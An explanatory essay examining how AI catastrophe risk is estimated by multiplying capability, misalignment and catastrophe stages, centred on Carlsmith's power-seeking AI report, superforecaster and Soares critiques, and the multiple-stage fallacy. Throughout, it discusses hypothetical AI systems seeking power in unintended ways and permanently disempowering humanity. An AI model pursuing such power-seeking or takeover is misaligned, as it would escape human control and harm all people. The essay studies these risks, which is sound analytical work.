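# Objections to splitting AI extinction risk into capability, misalignment and catastrophe

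## The three-stage calculation and what it leaves out

The three-stage calculation estimates the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) causes a catastrophe for humanity by multiplying three probabilities. The first, for the capability stage, is the probability that people will build AI capable enough to threaten humanity. The second, for the misalignment stage, is the probability that such AI, if built, will be misaligned, which for now can mean that it pursues objectives its makers did not intend. The third, for the catastrophe stage, is the probability that catastrophe will follow if the AI is both capable and misaligned. Researchers' slang for the resulting estimate is "p(doom)", a term they also use for estimates produced by other methods.

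### The arithmetic

The second and third factors are conditional probabilities. A conditional probability, with the notation P(B | A), is the probability of B on the supposition that A is true. Formally it equals P(A and B) divided by P(A), so P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A). Applying the same step again, with "A and B" in the place of A, yields the chain rule:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

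The three-stage calculation multiplies the probability of capable AI, the probability of misalignment given capable AI, and the probability of catastrophe given both. By the chain rule of probability, this product exactly equals the probability that all three stages occur. The equality holds however strongly the stages depend on one another, because each later factor is conditional on the earlier stages. An objection to the calculation therefore has to be about the numbers people put in or what they take the result to mean.

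Suppose, for illustration, that the three factors are 80%, 40% and 30%. Out of 1,000 equally likely futures, people build capable AI in 800. The AI is misaligned in 320 of those 800, and a catastrophe follows in 96 of those 320. The product is 9.6%.

But 96 is not the number of futures with an AI catastrophe in them. There are also 480 futures with capable AI that is not misaligned, and 200 in which nobody builds capable AI at all. Perhaps in 24 of the 480 somebody orders an obedient system to design a plague, and in 2 of the 200 some weaker AI sets off a disastrous war. The count is then 122, and the probability of catastrophe is 12.2%. In general:

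P(catastrophe) = P(capable AI) × P(misaligned | capable AI) × P(catastrophe | capable AI and misaligned) + P(catastrophe by omitted routes)

Omitted routes are ways to reach the catastrophe in which at least one of the listed stages is false. Their probability can itself be written out, as the sum of two products:

P(capable AI) × P(not misaligned | capable AI) × P(catastrophe | capable AI and not misaligned)

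P(no capable AI) × P(catastrophe | no capable AI)

The three-stage product is a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe, because the routes it omits can only add to that probability. The two are equal only if every omitted route has a probability of zero.

The bound relates one person's probabilities for one kind of catastrophe and one deadline. It does not correct for bad inputs. A forecaster who puts the misalignment stage at 40% when 4% would have been right may well overestimate the risk, even though the calculation omits some routes to catastrophe.

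### Carlsmith's premises

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021, updated 2022), a report he wrote at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, is a detailed example of the method. It has six premises about the period up to 2070. Carlsmith estimates the probability of each premise assuming that all the earlier ones are true.

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which confer power (science, strategy, engineering, persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power over people would do for those plans. He calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". 65%.
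2. There will be strong incentives to build them. 80%.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway. 40%.
4. Some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended ways and do serious harm, say more than $1 trillion of damage in total. 65%.
5. This power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity. 40%.
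6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe. 95%.

The product is 5.1%, which he reports as about 5%.

The two 40% figures lower the total most. On premise 3, he expected it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances, but he was much less sure how difficult it would be to build one that doesn't seek power in the circumstances it actually meets. Training that selects strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and tests might expose many of the faults before deployment. On premise 5, he reasoned that a trillion dollars of damage (about six Hurricane Katrinas, by his estimate) is far less severe than the whole species losing control, and that the world might respond effectively before things got that bad.

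The six-premise argument can be treated as three stages whose probabilities are multiplied together. Premises 1 and 2 belong roughly to the capability stage (52%), premise 3 to the misalignment stage (40%) and the last three to the catastrophe stage (about 25%). An appendix to the report has a version with only three premises: APS systems become feasible (65%), safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that are still attractive to deploy (35%), and the unsafe ones disempower humans on a scale that amounts to existential catastrophe (20%). Both versions come to about 5%. The middle figure is 35% rather than 40% because the short version does not assume strong incentives to build the systems, and without those incentives an unsafe system is less likely to look worth deploying.

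The three-premise version should give a probability at least as high as the six-premise version, because any future in which all six premises are true is also one in which all three are true, and the shorter version also includes some futures where the incentives were weak. Before rounding, however, it gives 4.6%, against 5.1% for the longer version. Carlsmith regards differences of this size as noise, which seems right, but the gap does indicate that the estimates are only loosely consistent with each other.

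He reported that low-end and high-end values for every premise gave totals from about 0.1% to about 40%, and that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations were on his mind. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall figure had risen to more than 10%. Faster AI progress alone can't explain the increase, because raising the first premise to 100% and leaving the others unchanged gives 7.9%, and raising the second to 100% as well gives just under 10%. He must have raised one of the later premises or given more weight to scenarios outside the premises. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), written as he was about to start a job at that AI company, he put the probability that AI destroys humanity's entire future in double digits, without giving a deadline or a list of premises.

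What does the 5% exclude? In the first place, power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe by 2070 although one of the premises is false, and Carlsmith says outright that his estimate is a lower bound for this reason. Someone might deploy a dangerous system by accident, when it was not even superficially attractive. Someone might build one out of scientific curiosity, with no strong incentive. A system that falls short of the APS definition might seek power anyway. For all of these together he would add "a percentage point or two", an adjustment he calls especially unprincipled. (In the comments on his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021) he allowed a good deal more room, doubting only that such routes exceed about half of the risk.)

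The other exclusion is broader, and he makes no adjustment for it. The report leaves out scenarios that do not centre on misaligned power-seeking, such as those in which AI puts too much power in the hands of the wrong people, or in which a misaligned system ruins the future without seeking power. This is a reasonable choice of subject, but it means that the 5% estimates only the risk from misaligned power-seeking. Anyone who quotes it as the total existential risk from AI is implicitly giving the omitted scenarios a probability of zero.

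### Why people split the risk up

A direct guess at the probability of catastrophe omits no routes, but Carlsmith argues that it can hide how many things have to go wrong together. Somebody who finds an AI takeover plausible may be picturing a single event, when it involves separate claims about what engineers can build, what companies will release, and whether governments fail to respond. Writing these claims down makes it easier to question each one. Gregory Lewis, commenting on the draft report, added that good geopolitical forecasters often work this way, because people tend to overrate the chance of dramatic events and to leap from an early sign to the final outcome, such as from an altercation to a war. Estimating the probability of each step usually lowers the overall figure, and the critics dispute whether it lowers it too far.

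The other reason is that it makes arguments between people more productive. Under the same post, Rob Bensinger objected that being about 95% confident that there would be no catastrophe was so far from his own view of the world that the method itself was probably at fault. Because the estimate was split into premises, Carlsmith could ask which ones Bensinger would put higher and, if the risk lay in scenarios where the premises are false, which scenarios those were. Open Philanthropy later commissioned outside reviews, and Carlsmith's *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* tabulates each reviewer's probabilities beside their main objections.

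The clearest example of separate estimates showing where people disagree comes from superforecasters, people selected for a record of accurate forecasts on questions that resolved within months or a few years. The forecasting firm Good Judgment put Carlsmith's premises to a group of them, and he published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). Their overall figure was 1%, against his original 5%. They gave higher probabilities than he had to the first three premises (80%, 90% and 58%), which include AI progress and the difficulty of alignment, and much lower ones to the last three (25%, 5% and 40%). Because the probabilities are multiplied together, each premise's contribution to the gap depends on the ratio between the two estimates. The largest ratio is at premise 5, where his 40% is eight times their 5%. At premises 4 and 6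 his figures are between two and three times theirs. The largest single part of the dispute is therefore whether serious AI failures would grow into humanity's permanent loss of control, which the two totals alone would not have shown.

Their six medians multiply to 0.2%, well below the 1% they gave for the whole. The two figures can differ without violating the chain rule because it applies to each person's probabilities, not to the group's median on each question. The product of group medians is therefore a poor estimate of what the group believes.

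### Which catastrophe

The word "catastrophe" in the third factor can refer to at least three different things, and the choice changes the number.

Extinction is the death of all humans. Disempowerment is humanity's permanent loss of control over its future, whether or not people survive. Existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith defines, following the philosopher Toby Ord, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, is broader than extinction. Extinction is the plainest example, but a permanent loss of control can be one too, even if billions of people are still alive. Ord doesn't settle how to measure potential, which could be, for example, by the best future still open to us or by the value we could expect if we followed the best available policy. He also counts any new kinds of moral agent that we give rise to as part of "humanity".

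Premise 6 addresses a real question, which is whether disempowerment is always an existential catastrophe. If the AI systems that took over went on to create something of great value, the loss would be smaller. Carlsmith thought this was unlikely to prevent an existential catastrophe and gave the premise 95%. The superforecasters' 40% implies they thought that a permanent loss of human control would more likely than not fall short of one. In his comments on their forecasts, Carlsmith called this premise substantially a matter of ethics and gave that as a reason not to defer to forecasters on it. Part of the gap between the two totals therefore doesn't come from different predictions about what AI will do.

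Public debate conflates these outcomes. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) called "doom" a catch-all and listed several well-known estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of extinction caused by AI at 10% to 20%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Amodei's figure is the highest, but it may be no more pessimistic than the others, since things can go really badly even if everyone survives.

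The differences can be large even within one person's views. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* sets out the estimates of Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026. He estimated a 22% chance of an AI takeover at some point and a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. These estimates cover different events. Takeover accounts for only 11 of the 20 percentage points, and other causes, such as a more destructive war, account for the other 9. The 20% also includes outcomes in which some humans survive.

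### Three meanings of "aligned"

The second factor, misalignment, has a similar problem, but a worse one for the calculation, because the definition of "misaligned" determines which routes to extinction the product of the three probabilities covers.

In the narrowest sense, an AI system is aligned if it tries to do what its user or designer wants, which Christiano calls intent alignment. Carlsmith's definition is similar. He counts behaviour as misaligned if the designers did not intend it and it comes from a problem with the system's objectives. A trading program that loses money because it misjudged a share price is incompetent but not misaligned. An AI system can be aligned in this sense even if what its user or designer wants is bad. In one of Carlsmith's footnotes, Bob, who wants only as many paperclips as possible, builds Fred, who wants the same, and Fred is fully aligned with Bob.

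A second sense is alignment with human values, meaning that the system wants what is good for people, or at least what they would endorse on reflection. Fred fails that test, and so does an AI that faithfully helps a dictator. A cleaning robot with no views on politics or romance doesn't share human values in any full sense, but it doesn't need to, which is one reason to prefer the narrower definition for engineering purposes.

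The third sense applies to a society's institutions as a whole. Each AI system might do what its owner asks while the companies, markets and governments that rely on these systems stop serving the people who live under them. Andrew Critch and David Krueger's framework partly covers this sense by distinguishing cases by how many people and how many AI systems are involved, and Critch has argued that the case of many people with many systems deserves the most attention. Carlsmith disagrees, and limits his report to aligning AI with the intentions of a designer or a set of designers. He says he would feel substantially better about the future if that problem were solved.

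In 24 of the 1,000 futures, an obedient system designed a plague because somebody told it to. If "misaligned" means disobedient, those 24 belong to the omitted routes, and the product is 9.6%. If it means "contrary to human values", they count towards the product, which rises to 12%. The total is 12.2% either way. Two people can therefore agree about every future and still report different products. Someone who estimates the second factor using one sense and the third using the other will get a product that doesn't measure the risk under either.

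There are three kinds of objection to the three-stage calculation. One is that multiplying stage by stage gives people too low an estimate, chiefly because they don't fully assume that the earlier stages have happened when they estimate the later ones. Another is that misalignment comes in degrees, so a single yes-or-no factor lumps together systems with very different chances of causing a catastrophe. The last is that misuse (people doing harm with AI that does what they ask) and gradual disempowerment (humans losing influence in many small steps as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state) can both end in catastrophe without passing through the misalignment stage.

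## Hidden dependence between the stages

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) who has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, distrusts any estimate that comes from multiplying stage by stage. In 2016 he coined the name "multiple-stage fallacy" for underestimating an event by splitting it into many stages and multiplying. Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), a reply from a blogger whose own estimate Yudkowsky had ridiculed, quotes the charge. It has three parts:

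1. People multiply unconditional probabilities where they need conditional ones. Even those who know the rule don't change their minds enough when they merely imagine that the earlier stages have happened.
2. People forget that there may be other ways to reach the outcome, so that some of the listed stages need not happen.
3. People tend to give middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages makes anything look improbable. A motivated sceptic will be tempted to lengthen the list.

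The forgotten alternatives are the omitted routes, which the chain rule does not cover. Middling answers distort the total mostly when the list is long, since each extra stage at 50% halves it. Failing to condition properly can distort even a three-stage calculation, and it is hard to detect because a forecaster can write "given the earlier stages" beside every factor and still choose the numbers without taking those stages into account.

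### Silver's six stages

Yudkowsky was reacting to an August 2015 article by Nate Silver, the statistician who ran the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight. In the article, which was about Donald Trump's "six stages of doom", Silver gave Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* lists the stages as a free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the Iowa and New Hampshire votes, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and the endgame. It says Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance of getting through each one. Multiplying six 50% chances gives about 1.6%, which rounds to 2%.

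By March 2016 Trump had got through four of the six stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance that he would get through the other two, but prediction markets, where people bet on such outcomes, put his chance at 74%, according to Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. Yudkowsky thinks Silver had imagined the Trump of August 2015 trying to win delegates the following spring, rather than a candidate who had already beaten expectations four times. The last two stages were also closely linked. Trump won so many delegates that there was no fight at the convention, so the endgame, which Silver had counted as a separate stage, was close to automatic.

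Silver's later forecasts fit the diagnosis. He gave Trump about a 5% chance in September 2015, according to New America's *Democracy's Revenge*, and 12 or 13% in early January 2016, according to Fortune (2016). Iowa had not yet voted in January, so Trump had passed at most two of the six stages. A 50% chance at each of the other four would have given him about 6% overall, half of Silver's figure. Silver seems to have rated Trump's chances in the later stages higher after watching him survive the autumn than when he had only supposed that Trump would.

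The comparison with the markets is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Besides knowing that Trump had passed four stages, bettors in March knew how many delegates he had and which rivals had dropped out. In August, Silver needed the average chance of passing the last two stages across all the ways Trump might pass the first four, some of them very narrow, and that average could have been well below 74%. Correcting the last two stages wouldn't have fixed the forecast either, because with the first four left at 50% each and the last two at a combined 74%, the total is still only 4.6%.

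Silver had other explanations for his error. In his post-mortem, which Wang (2016) discusses in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, he admitted that he had not built a real statistical model and that he should have started from a probability of 10–12%. The case illustrates how a forecaster can fail to condition on earlier stages, but it is one forecast with several faults, so it doesn't show how often multiplying stages goes wrong.

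### A common cause in numbers

Stages can depend on each other even if none of them causes another, because they can share a common cause, an underlying fact that makes several of them more or less likely together.

Suppose that there is a 50% chance that some common cause is present. If it is present, each of three stages has a 90% chance of happening. If it is absent, each has a 10% chance. Taken alone, every stage has a probability of 50%, and somebody who multiplies these three figures gets 12.5%. Now count what happens in 2,000 equally likely futures:

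| | Cause present | Cause absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| After the first stage | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| After the second stage | 810 | 10 | 820 |
| After the third stage | 729 | 1 | 730 |

All three stages happen in 730 of the 2,000 futures, or 36.5%, almost three times the naive answer. The conditional probabilities in the chain rule are 50%, then 82% (820 out of 1,000), then 89% (730 out of 820). They rise because each stage that happens is evidence that the cause is present. The probability of the cause rises from 50% to 90% after one stage and to nearly 99% after two.

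A partial correction leaves much of the error in place. A forecaster who moves only halfway from 50% to the right figure at each later stage will use 66% and 69.5% and get a total of 23%.

Sudden jumps in AI capabilities could be a common cause of misalignment and catastrophe. They would make misalignment more likely because tests on weaker systems would reveal little about the stronger ones that followed, and catastrophe more likely because people would have little time to respond. Another possible common cause is that companies and governments are bad at handling dangers of this kind, in which case they would probably both deploy unsafe systems and mishandle the aftermath.

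Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, made this objection to Carlsmith's estimate in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021). He argued that the future usually surprises us, so if the first one or two stages that somebody named in advance happen as predicted, some underlying force is probably driving the whole series. The later stages should then get probabilities high enough that they would otherwise look overconfident.

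### Supposing something and finding it out

In probability theory, if you learn A and nothing else changes, your new probability for B should equal the probability you previously gave B when supposing A. Yudkowsky claims that people don't reason this way. Kaufman rejects most of Yudkowsky's criticism, but he accepts this point and counts it as a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

An experiment supports this. Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012), in *Updating*, asked Princeton undergraduates about pairs of swing states in the 1992 presidential election. One group watched the experimenter look up whether Bill Clinton had won or lost the first state, then estimated the probability that the second had gone the same way. Their estimates averaged 64%. Another group only supposed the result in the first state, and averaged 53%. A control group, who heard nothing about a first state, averaged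 51%, so supposing a result barely changed people's estimates. The two states had gone the same way in 60% of the pairs, so the students who learned the result overestimated slightly, but they were more accurate overall. Those who supposed it scored about as well as if they had answered 50% every time.

The sample was small, with 20 people in each group, and two other experiments in the same paper complicate the result. In those experiments, the students estimated what was on one half of a card after either seeing or supposing what was on the other half. Those who supposed made larger errors, but the two groups' average answers were almost the same. Supposing can evidently make people less accurate without consistently biasing their answers in one direction.

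Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2024), in *Contingent Belief Updating*, ran a cleaner test online. A computer picked one of two bags at random and drew a ball from it. Participants knew how many blue and orange balls each bag held, and judged which bag the ball came from. Some saw the ball's colour before judging, while others said what they would believe if it were, for example, orange. Having to imagine the colour increased the average distance from the correct answer by more than 50% and made people infer too little from the ball. The effect was larger when the colour was strong evidence. This matters for Yudkowsky's argument because a stage that a sceptic considers very unlikely would, if it happened, be strong evidence against the sceptic's general outlook.

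The same experiment tested a possible remedy. Having participants consider both colours side by side eliminated the extra error when a blue ball was as informative about one bag as an orange ball was about the other, but didn't help otherwise. A forecaster might similarly estimate the catastrophe stage twice, supposing first that alignment proves hard and then that it proves easy. But there is little reason to expect that discovering alignment is hard would be as informative as discovering it is easy.

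People make a related mistake when they vote. A vote matters only if the other votes are evenly split, so a strategic voter should consider what an even split would reveal about what the others know. Esponda and Vespa (2014, *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory*) found that 50% to 80% of participants in a laboratory election failed to vote as this reasoning requires, mainly because they had trouble drawing information from a hypothetical event.

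Zhao and colleagues suggest that supposing is so much weaker because of a failure of imagination, since few of us can anticipate what else we would believe if we found lions roaming the neighbourhood. A real surprise also makes people look for an explanation, which then changes their other beliefs, whereas they can easily treat a supposition as a stipulation and leave everything else as it was. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post supplied the missing explanation for Kaufman's estimate for cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later. Kaufman had given roughly a 3% chance that getting frozen and staying frozen would go well. The commenter pointed out that if it did, a likely reason would be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would be more likely to develop the technology for revival.

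These experiments involve a single supposition about cards, balls or votes. The three-stage calculation requires people to make one supposition on top of another, about a world nobody has seen. They are unlikely to do better at this, but nobody has measured how much worse they do.

### Disagreement among the reviewers

The outside reviews of Carlsmith's report seem to offer a way to check for dependence in real estimates. The report's six premises form 15 pairs, and the reviewers' estimates are positively correlated for 13 of them. In those pairs, reviewers who gave one premise a higher probability than their peers did tended to give the other a higher probability too. If each correlation were equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the rest, the chance of two or fewer negatives would be about 0.4%.

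That figure deserves very little weight. The 15 correlations are not independent, because they come from the same handful of people. The count leaves out one anonymous reviewer. Soares gave one high figure for a group of premises, and the count includes him by dividing that figure equally among them, which builds some agreement between premises into the data.

Even a solid correlation between people's answers would not show that the stages depend on one another in any one person's beliefs, which is what the objection needs. Suppose an optimist gives every stage 10% and a pessimist gives every stage 90%. Their answers are perfectly correlated, yet each can consistently regard the stages as independent, so that learning about one would change nothing about the next. Stages can also be dependent when there is no such correlation. If a hundred people all hold the beliefs in the common-cause example,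 each person's stages depend heavily on one another, but there is no correlation between people because their answers don't vary.

When someone isn't sure which of two people to believe, the disagreement between those people makes the stages dependent in that person's own beliefs. Someone who gives the optimist and the pessimist equal credence is in the same position as in the common-cause example, and the common cause is that the pessimist understands the situation. Averaging the two people's answers at each stage and then multiplying the averages gives 12.5%. The undecided person should instead believe 36.5%, which is the result of multiplying each person's answers first and then averaging the two products.

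This leads to an argument for deference. People usually estimate the risk from AI because somebody else has said that it is high. If a sceptic thought the early stages were unlikely and they happen anyway, the sceptic has learned that the other person's way of thinking predicts better. The sceptic should then move towards the other person's view of the remaining stages, even without understanding why that person was right. Similarly, an investor who has lost money betting against the same rival three days in a row has reason to hesitate on the fourth, even without finding a flaw in their own analysis.

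A theorem about logical induction takes this idea to its limit. Logical induction is a formal theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power can assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Suppose a simple procedure generates an endless list of statements that could all be true together. The probability the reasoner gives the next statement, assuming all the earlier ones are true, approaches 100% further down the list, however improbable the statements look individually. The reasoner comes to trust the procedure without knowing why it works. The theorem supports the general idea that a source can earn deference on later stages, but it doesn't determine how long that trust takes to build up, so it gives no number for a list of three or six.

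The argument from deference also depends on who has made predictions. Soares, in some off-the-cuff figures, was higher than Carlsmith on all six premises, while the superforecasters were higher only on the first three. Treating the superforecasters' medians as if they were one person's view, for the sake of illustration, the products are:

| | First three premises all true | Last three true, given the first three |
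|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 42% | 0.5% |
| Carlsmith | 21% | 25% |
| Soares | 77% | 90% |

Someone who trusts the superforecasters and Carlsmith equally and ignores Soares would average their figures for the last three premises to get about 13%. If the first three premises came true, that person should trust the superforecasters twice as much as Carlsmith, because they had given that outcome twice the probability, and the estimate should fall to about 9%. If the person initially trusts Soares as much as the other two, the simple average is 38%, and it should rise to 53% after the first three premises come true. Whether the early stages coming true is evidence for catastrophe therefore depends on how much one trusted Soares at the start.

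### Carlsmith's replies

Carlsmith had warned in his report that people may fail to imagine updating on earlier premises and so treat the premises as less correlated than they are. In his replies to Soares, he agreed that success in predicting the early stages should raise confidence in the later ones. He suggested some common causes: a fast or concentrated take-off (AI going quickly from modest to overwhelming abilities, perhaps in a single project), general incompetence in society's response, or Yudkowsky being "right about stuff in general".

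But he doubted that the stages are very closely linked in the world itself. The absolute difficulty of alignment seemed to him to have little to do with when capable AI arrives or how well society responds, so the most likely links between them are facts about whose judgement to trust. He also thought a reasonable person could have largely separate doubts about the claims "AI will happen by 2070", "alignment is a problem" and "we will fail and all die".

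This reply rules out some ways in which the stages might be connected, but it doesn't show that a forecaster can treat them as independent. The probabilities describe what somebody believes, and beliefs about two events can be linked even when neither event affects the other. If you toss a bent coin without knowing which way it is bent, a first head should make you expect more heads, although no toss affects another. In addition, the misalignment stage concerns whether the AI that people actually build will be misaligned. That depends partly on how much time and effort go into alignment, even if the underlying technical problem is equally hard in every future.

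His general answer to the charge of a multiple-stage fallacy is that some predictions do require several separate things to happen. If somebody predicts that you will win the lottery and then soon be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, multiplying the probabilities is correct. One has to work out how many separate claims an argument contains and, where a common cause drives several of them, make that cause a separate premise. He suggests that Silver could have directly estimated how likely Trump was to be a very effective campaigner, while allowing that Trump might win even if he wasn't. In the worked example, this means estimating the probability of the cause first and then calculating the two columns separately, which gives 36.5% without having to imagine being surprised.

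Carlsmith conceded most on the link between serious damage and disempowerment, his fourth and fifth premises. Soares argued that few systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, since the usefulness of an AI's thinking may rise sharply with small improvements in its quality. Carlsmith was sympathetic and said he had been considering a change to his fifth premise to reflect a closer connection. Raising the probability of that premise from 40% to 80%, with the others unchanged, would double his overall estimate from 5.1% to 10.3%.

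The two men still disagreed about what would follow a disaster that people survived. Soares pointed to the coronavirus, a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, and predicted that it would not end research that makes viruses more dangerous worldwide. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling but cited the public reaction to the much smaller nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. If a rogue AI crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, he could imagine research bans and nations threatening to bomb one another's computing centres. Soares granted that such a disaster might be enough, but doubted that an AI would ever be dangerous enough to cause it and still weak enough to be stopped.

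### When dependence lowers the risk

If that kind of backlash is likely, one AI disaster makes a later and worse one less probable. Dependence between the stages can therefore be negative, in which case multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent overestimates the risk.

Suppose that generous funding for every kind of AI research makes capable AI more likely and a failure of alignment less likely, and that there is a 50% chance that the funding exists. With it, capable AI has a 90% chance and a failure of alignment has a 10% chance. Without it, the two figures are reversed. Each stage has a 50% chance overall, so multiplying them gives 25%, but the true probability of both is 9%. Somebody who doesn't update enough on the supposition of capable AI will therefore overestimate the risk. The same mistake leads to an underestimate when a common cause pushes both stages in the same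 direction.

Mishandling timing can make the estimate too high or too low. Suppose that capable AI has a 40% chance of arriving by 2040, with a 50% chance of being misaligned if it does. Suppose it has a further 40% chance of arriving between 2040 and 2100, when extra decades of safety work have cut the chance of misalignment to 20%. For the whole period up to 2100, the capability stage is 80% and the misalignment stage is 35%, which multiply to 28%. A forecaster who extends the deadline from 2040 to 2100 and raises the capability stage to 80%, but leaves the misalignment stage at 50%, will get 40%. A forecaster who shortens the deadline to 2040 but keeps the 35% will get 14% when the right answer is 20%. Soares, though pessimistic, told Carlsmith that he would give humanity much better odds if human-level AI arrived only after 2070.

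## The number of stages and the pull towards middling probabilities

The third part of Yudkowsky's charge was that people tend to give middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages makes anything look improbable. Soares turned this into a specific argument about Carlsmith's 5% in his *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Somebody who splits a claim into stages wants to look reasonably uncertain about each one.
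2. In practice, that means giving each stage a probability not far from 50%.
3. People do this however many stages there are.
4. A list of n stages will therefore tend to produce a total of about 1 in 2^n, whatever the claim is about. Six stages give 1 in 64, or 1.6%, and three give 1 in 8, or 12.5%.
5. Carlsmith has a six-stage and a three-stage version, and his 5% lies between those two totals, close to their geometric mean (the square root of their product, here 4.4%).
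6. His 5% may therefore mostly be a product of the method, and tell us little about AI.

Most of the trouble comes from the third premise. Splitting an event into smaller steps doesn't change how likely it is, so the probability of each step has to rise as the number of steps grows. If somebody divides a stage with a 50% chance into two equally likely steps, each step needs a probability of about 71%. The table shows how quickly the total falls if people ignore this, and what probability they would have to give each step to keep the total at 50%.

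| Number of stages | Total if each stage gets 50% | Typical probability per stage for a total of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 79% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 89% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 93% |

Figures like those in the last column make people uncomfortable. When prediction markets gave Trump a 74% chance of passing both of Silver's last two stages, Yudkowsky worked out that this meant roughly 90% for one and 80% for the other, and remarked that those figures would have sounded overconfident without a market to support them. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, people who have read the research on overconfidence are most at risk of choosing middling probabilities instead, because they have learned to distrust figures like 90%.

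### Did the default produce the 5%?

An estimate can be close to a default without having come from it. Soares's argument also predicts about 1.6% for the six-stage version and about 12.5%, eight times as high, for the three-stage version. It doesn't predict the geometric mean of the two for either version. Carlsmith's three-stage estimate was slightly lower than his six-stage one, at 4.6% against 5.1%. His typical probability per stage was about 36% with three stages and 61% with six. A forecaster who says 50% out of habit wouldn't adjust the stages like that, but one who checks the total would. Carlsmith may well have chosen the later set of numbers to agree with the earlier set, in which case the agreement isn't independent evidence for 5%. Even then, something other than a habit of saying 50% determined at least one of the two sets.

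The individual premises give Soares more support. Carlsmith's six probabilities range from 40% to 95%, but four of them are 65%, 40%, 65% and 40%, which multiply to 6.8%. Somebody with no opinion who assigned 50% to each of those four stages would get about the same result, 6.3%. That is grounds for suspicion, though a person who has thought hard about a question can also end up near 50%.

A bigger problem for the argument is that undoing the pull can lower the estimate. In the three-stage version Carlsmith gave 65%, 35% and 20%. If modesty had moved each of these a quarter of the way towards 50%, the figures he really believed would have been 70%, 30% and 10%, which multiply to 2.1%. The estimate falls because two of the three figures were below 50%. In the six-stage version the pull can't have moved his figures more than about a tenth of the way towards 50%, or his true figure for the last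 premise would be above 100%. Undoing a pull of that size raises the total only from 5.1% to 5.6%.

A pull towards the middle can't by itself have turned a high estimate into Carlsmith's 5%. For the last of the three stages, Soares gave 95% and Carlsmith gave 20%. Someone who believes 95% and wants to sound modest might say 65%, but would hardly say 20%. Carlsmith explained that he puts more weight than Soares on hopeful possibilities: that alignment is easy, that progress is gradual, and that society responds competently. He therefore has substantial doubt about several premises that Soares puts above 90%, and together these doubts make his overall estimate much lower. Soares may be right that the doubts are unreasonable, but he has to show this for each premise.

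Soares also tried the method on himself. For the three-stage version he gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He guessed that using six stages would lower the figure, then checked by choosing numbers off the cuff, to the nearest five points: 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. He was certain there would be strong incentives to build the systems (the first 100%), so the two versions describe very nearly the same event for him, and the results should have matched. Instead, the six-stage result was about a tenth lower. Rounding could explain some of the drop, but it was in the direction he predicted, even though he knew about the error and was watching for it. The drop is also small compared with the gap between 77% and 5%.

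He thought even 77% was too low, because he expected to raise his conditional probabilities on reflection and wanted to add something for omitted routes to catastrophe.

### Turning the argument round

Carlsmith's appendix also contains positively phrased versions of the argument, which set out how things could go well. In the three-stage version, humanity escapes if any one of the premises fails, leaving aside routes to catastrophe that the argument omits. Carlsmith's figures imply a 35% chance that the systems don't become feasible by 2070, a 42% chance that they do but safe ones aren't much harder to build, and an 18% chance that safe ones are much harder to build but the unsafe ones don't disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale. These add up to 95%, which leaves the same 5% risk as before.

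Soares replied that this doesn't answer his objection, because a catastrophe still requires every premise to be true. Someone who gives 50% to each claim will also give 50% to its opposite, so rewording the claims doesn't change the overall probability. Carlsmith answered that he had meant the positive versions to deal with a different bias. Some people consider scepticism a virtue and give a low probability to whatever claim they are shown, so the wording does affect their estimates.

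Soares wanted a case for survival in which several things all have to go right. In his example, humanity is alive in 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem turns out to be pretty easy, and the research culture takes alignment seriously and is competent at it. Someone trying to sound suitably uncertain might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which leaves a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares stressed that these weren't his own numbers. He argued that a person can sound equally modest while giving a 5% or a 77.5% chance of catastrophe, depending on whether catastrophe or survival is the outcome that requires several conditions to hold.

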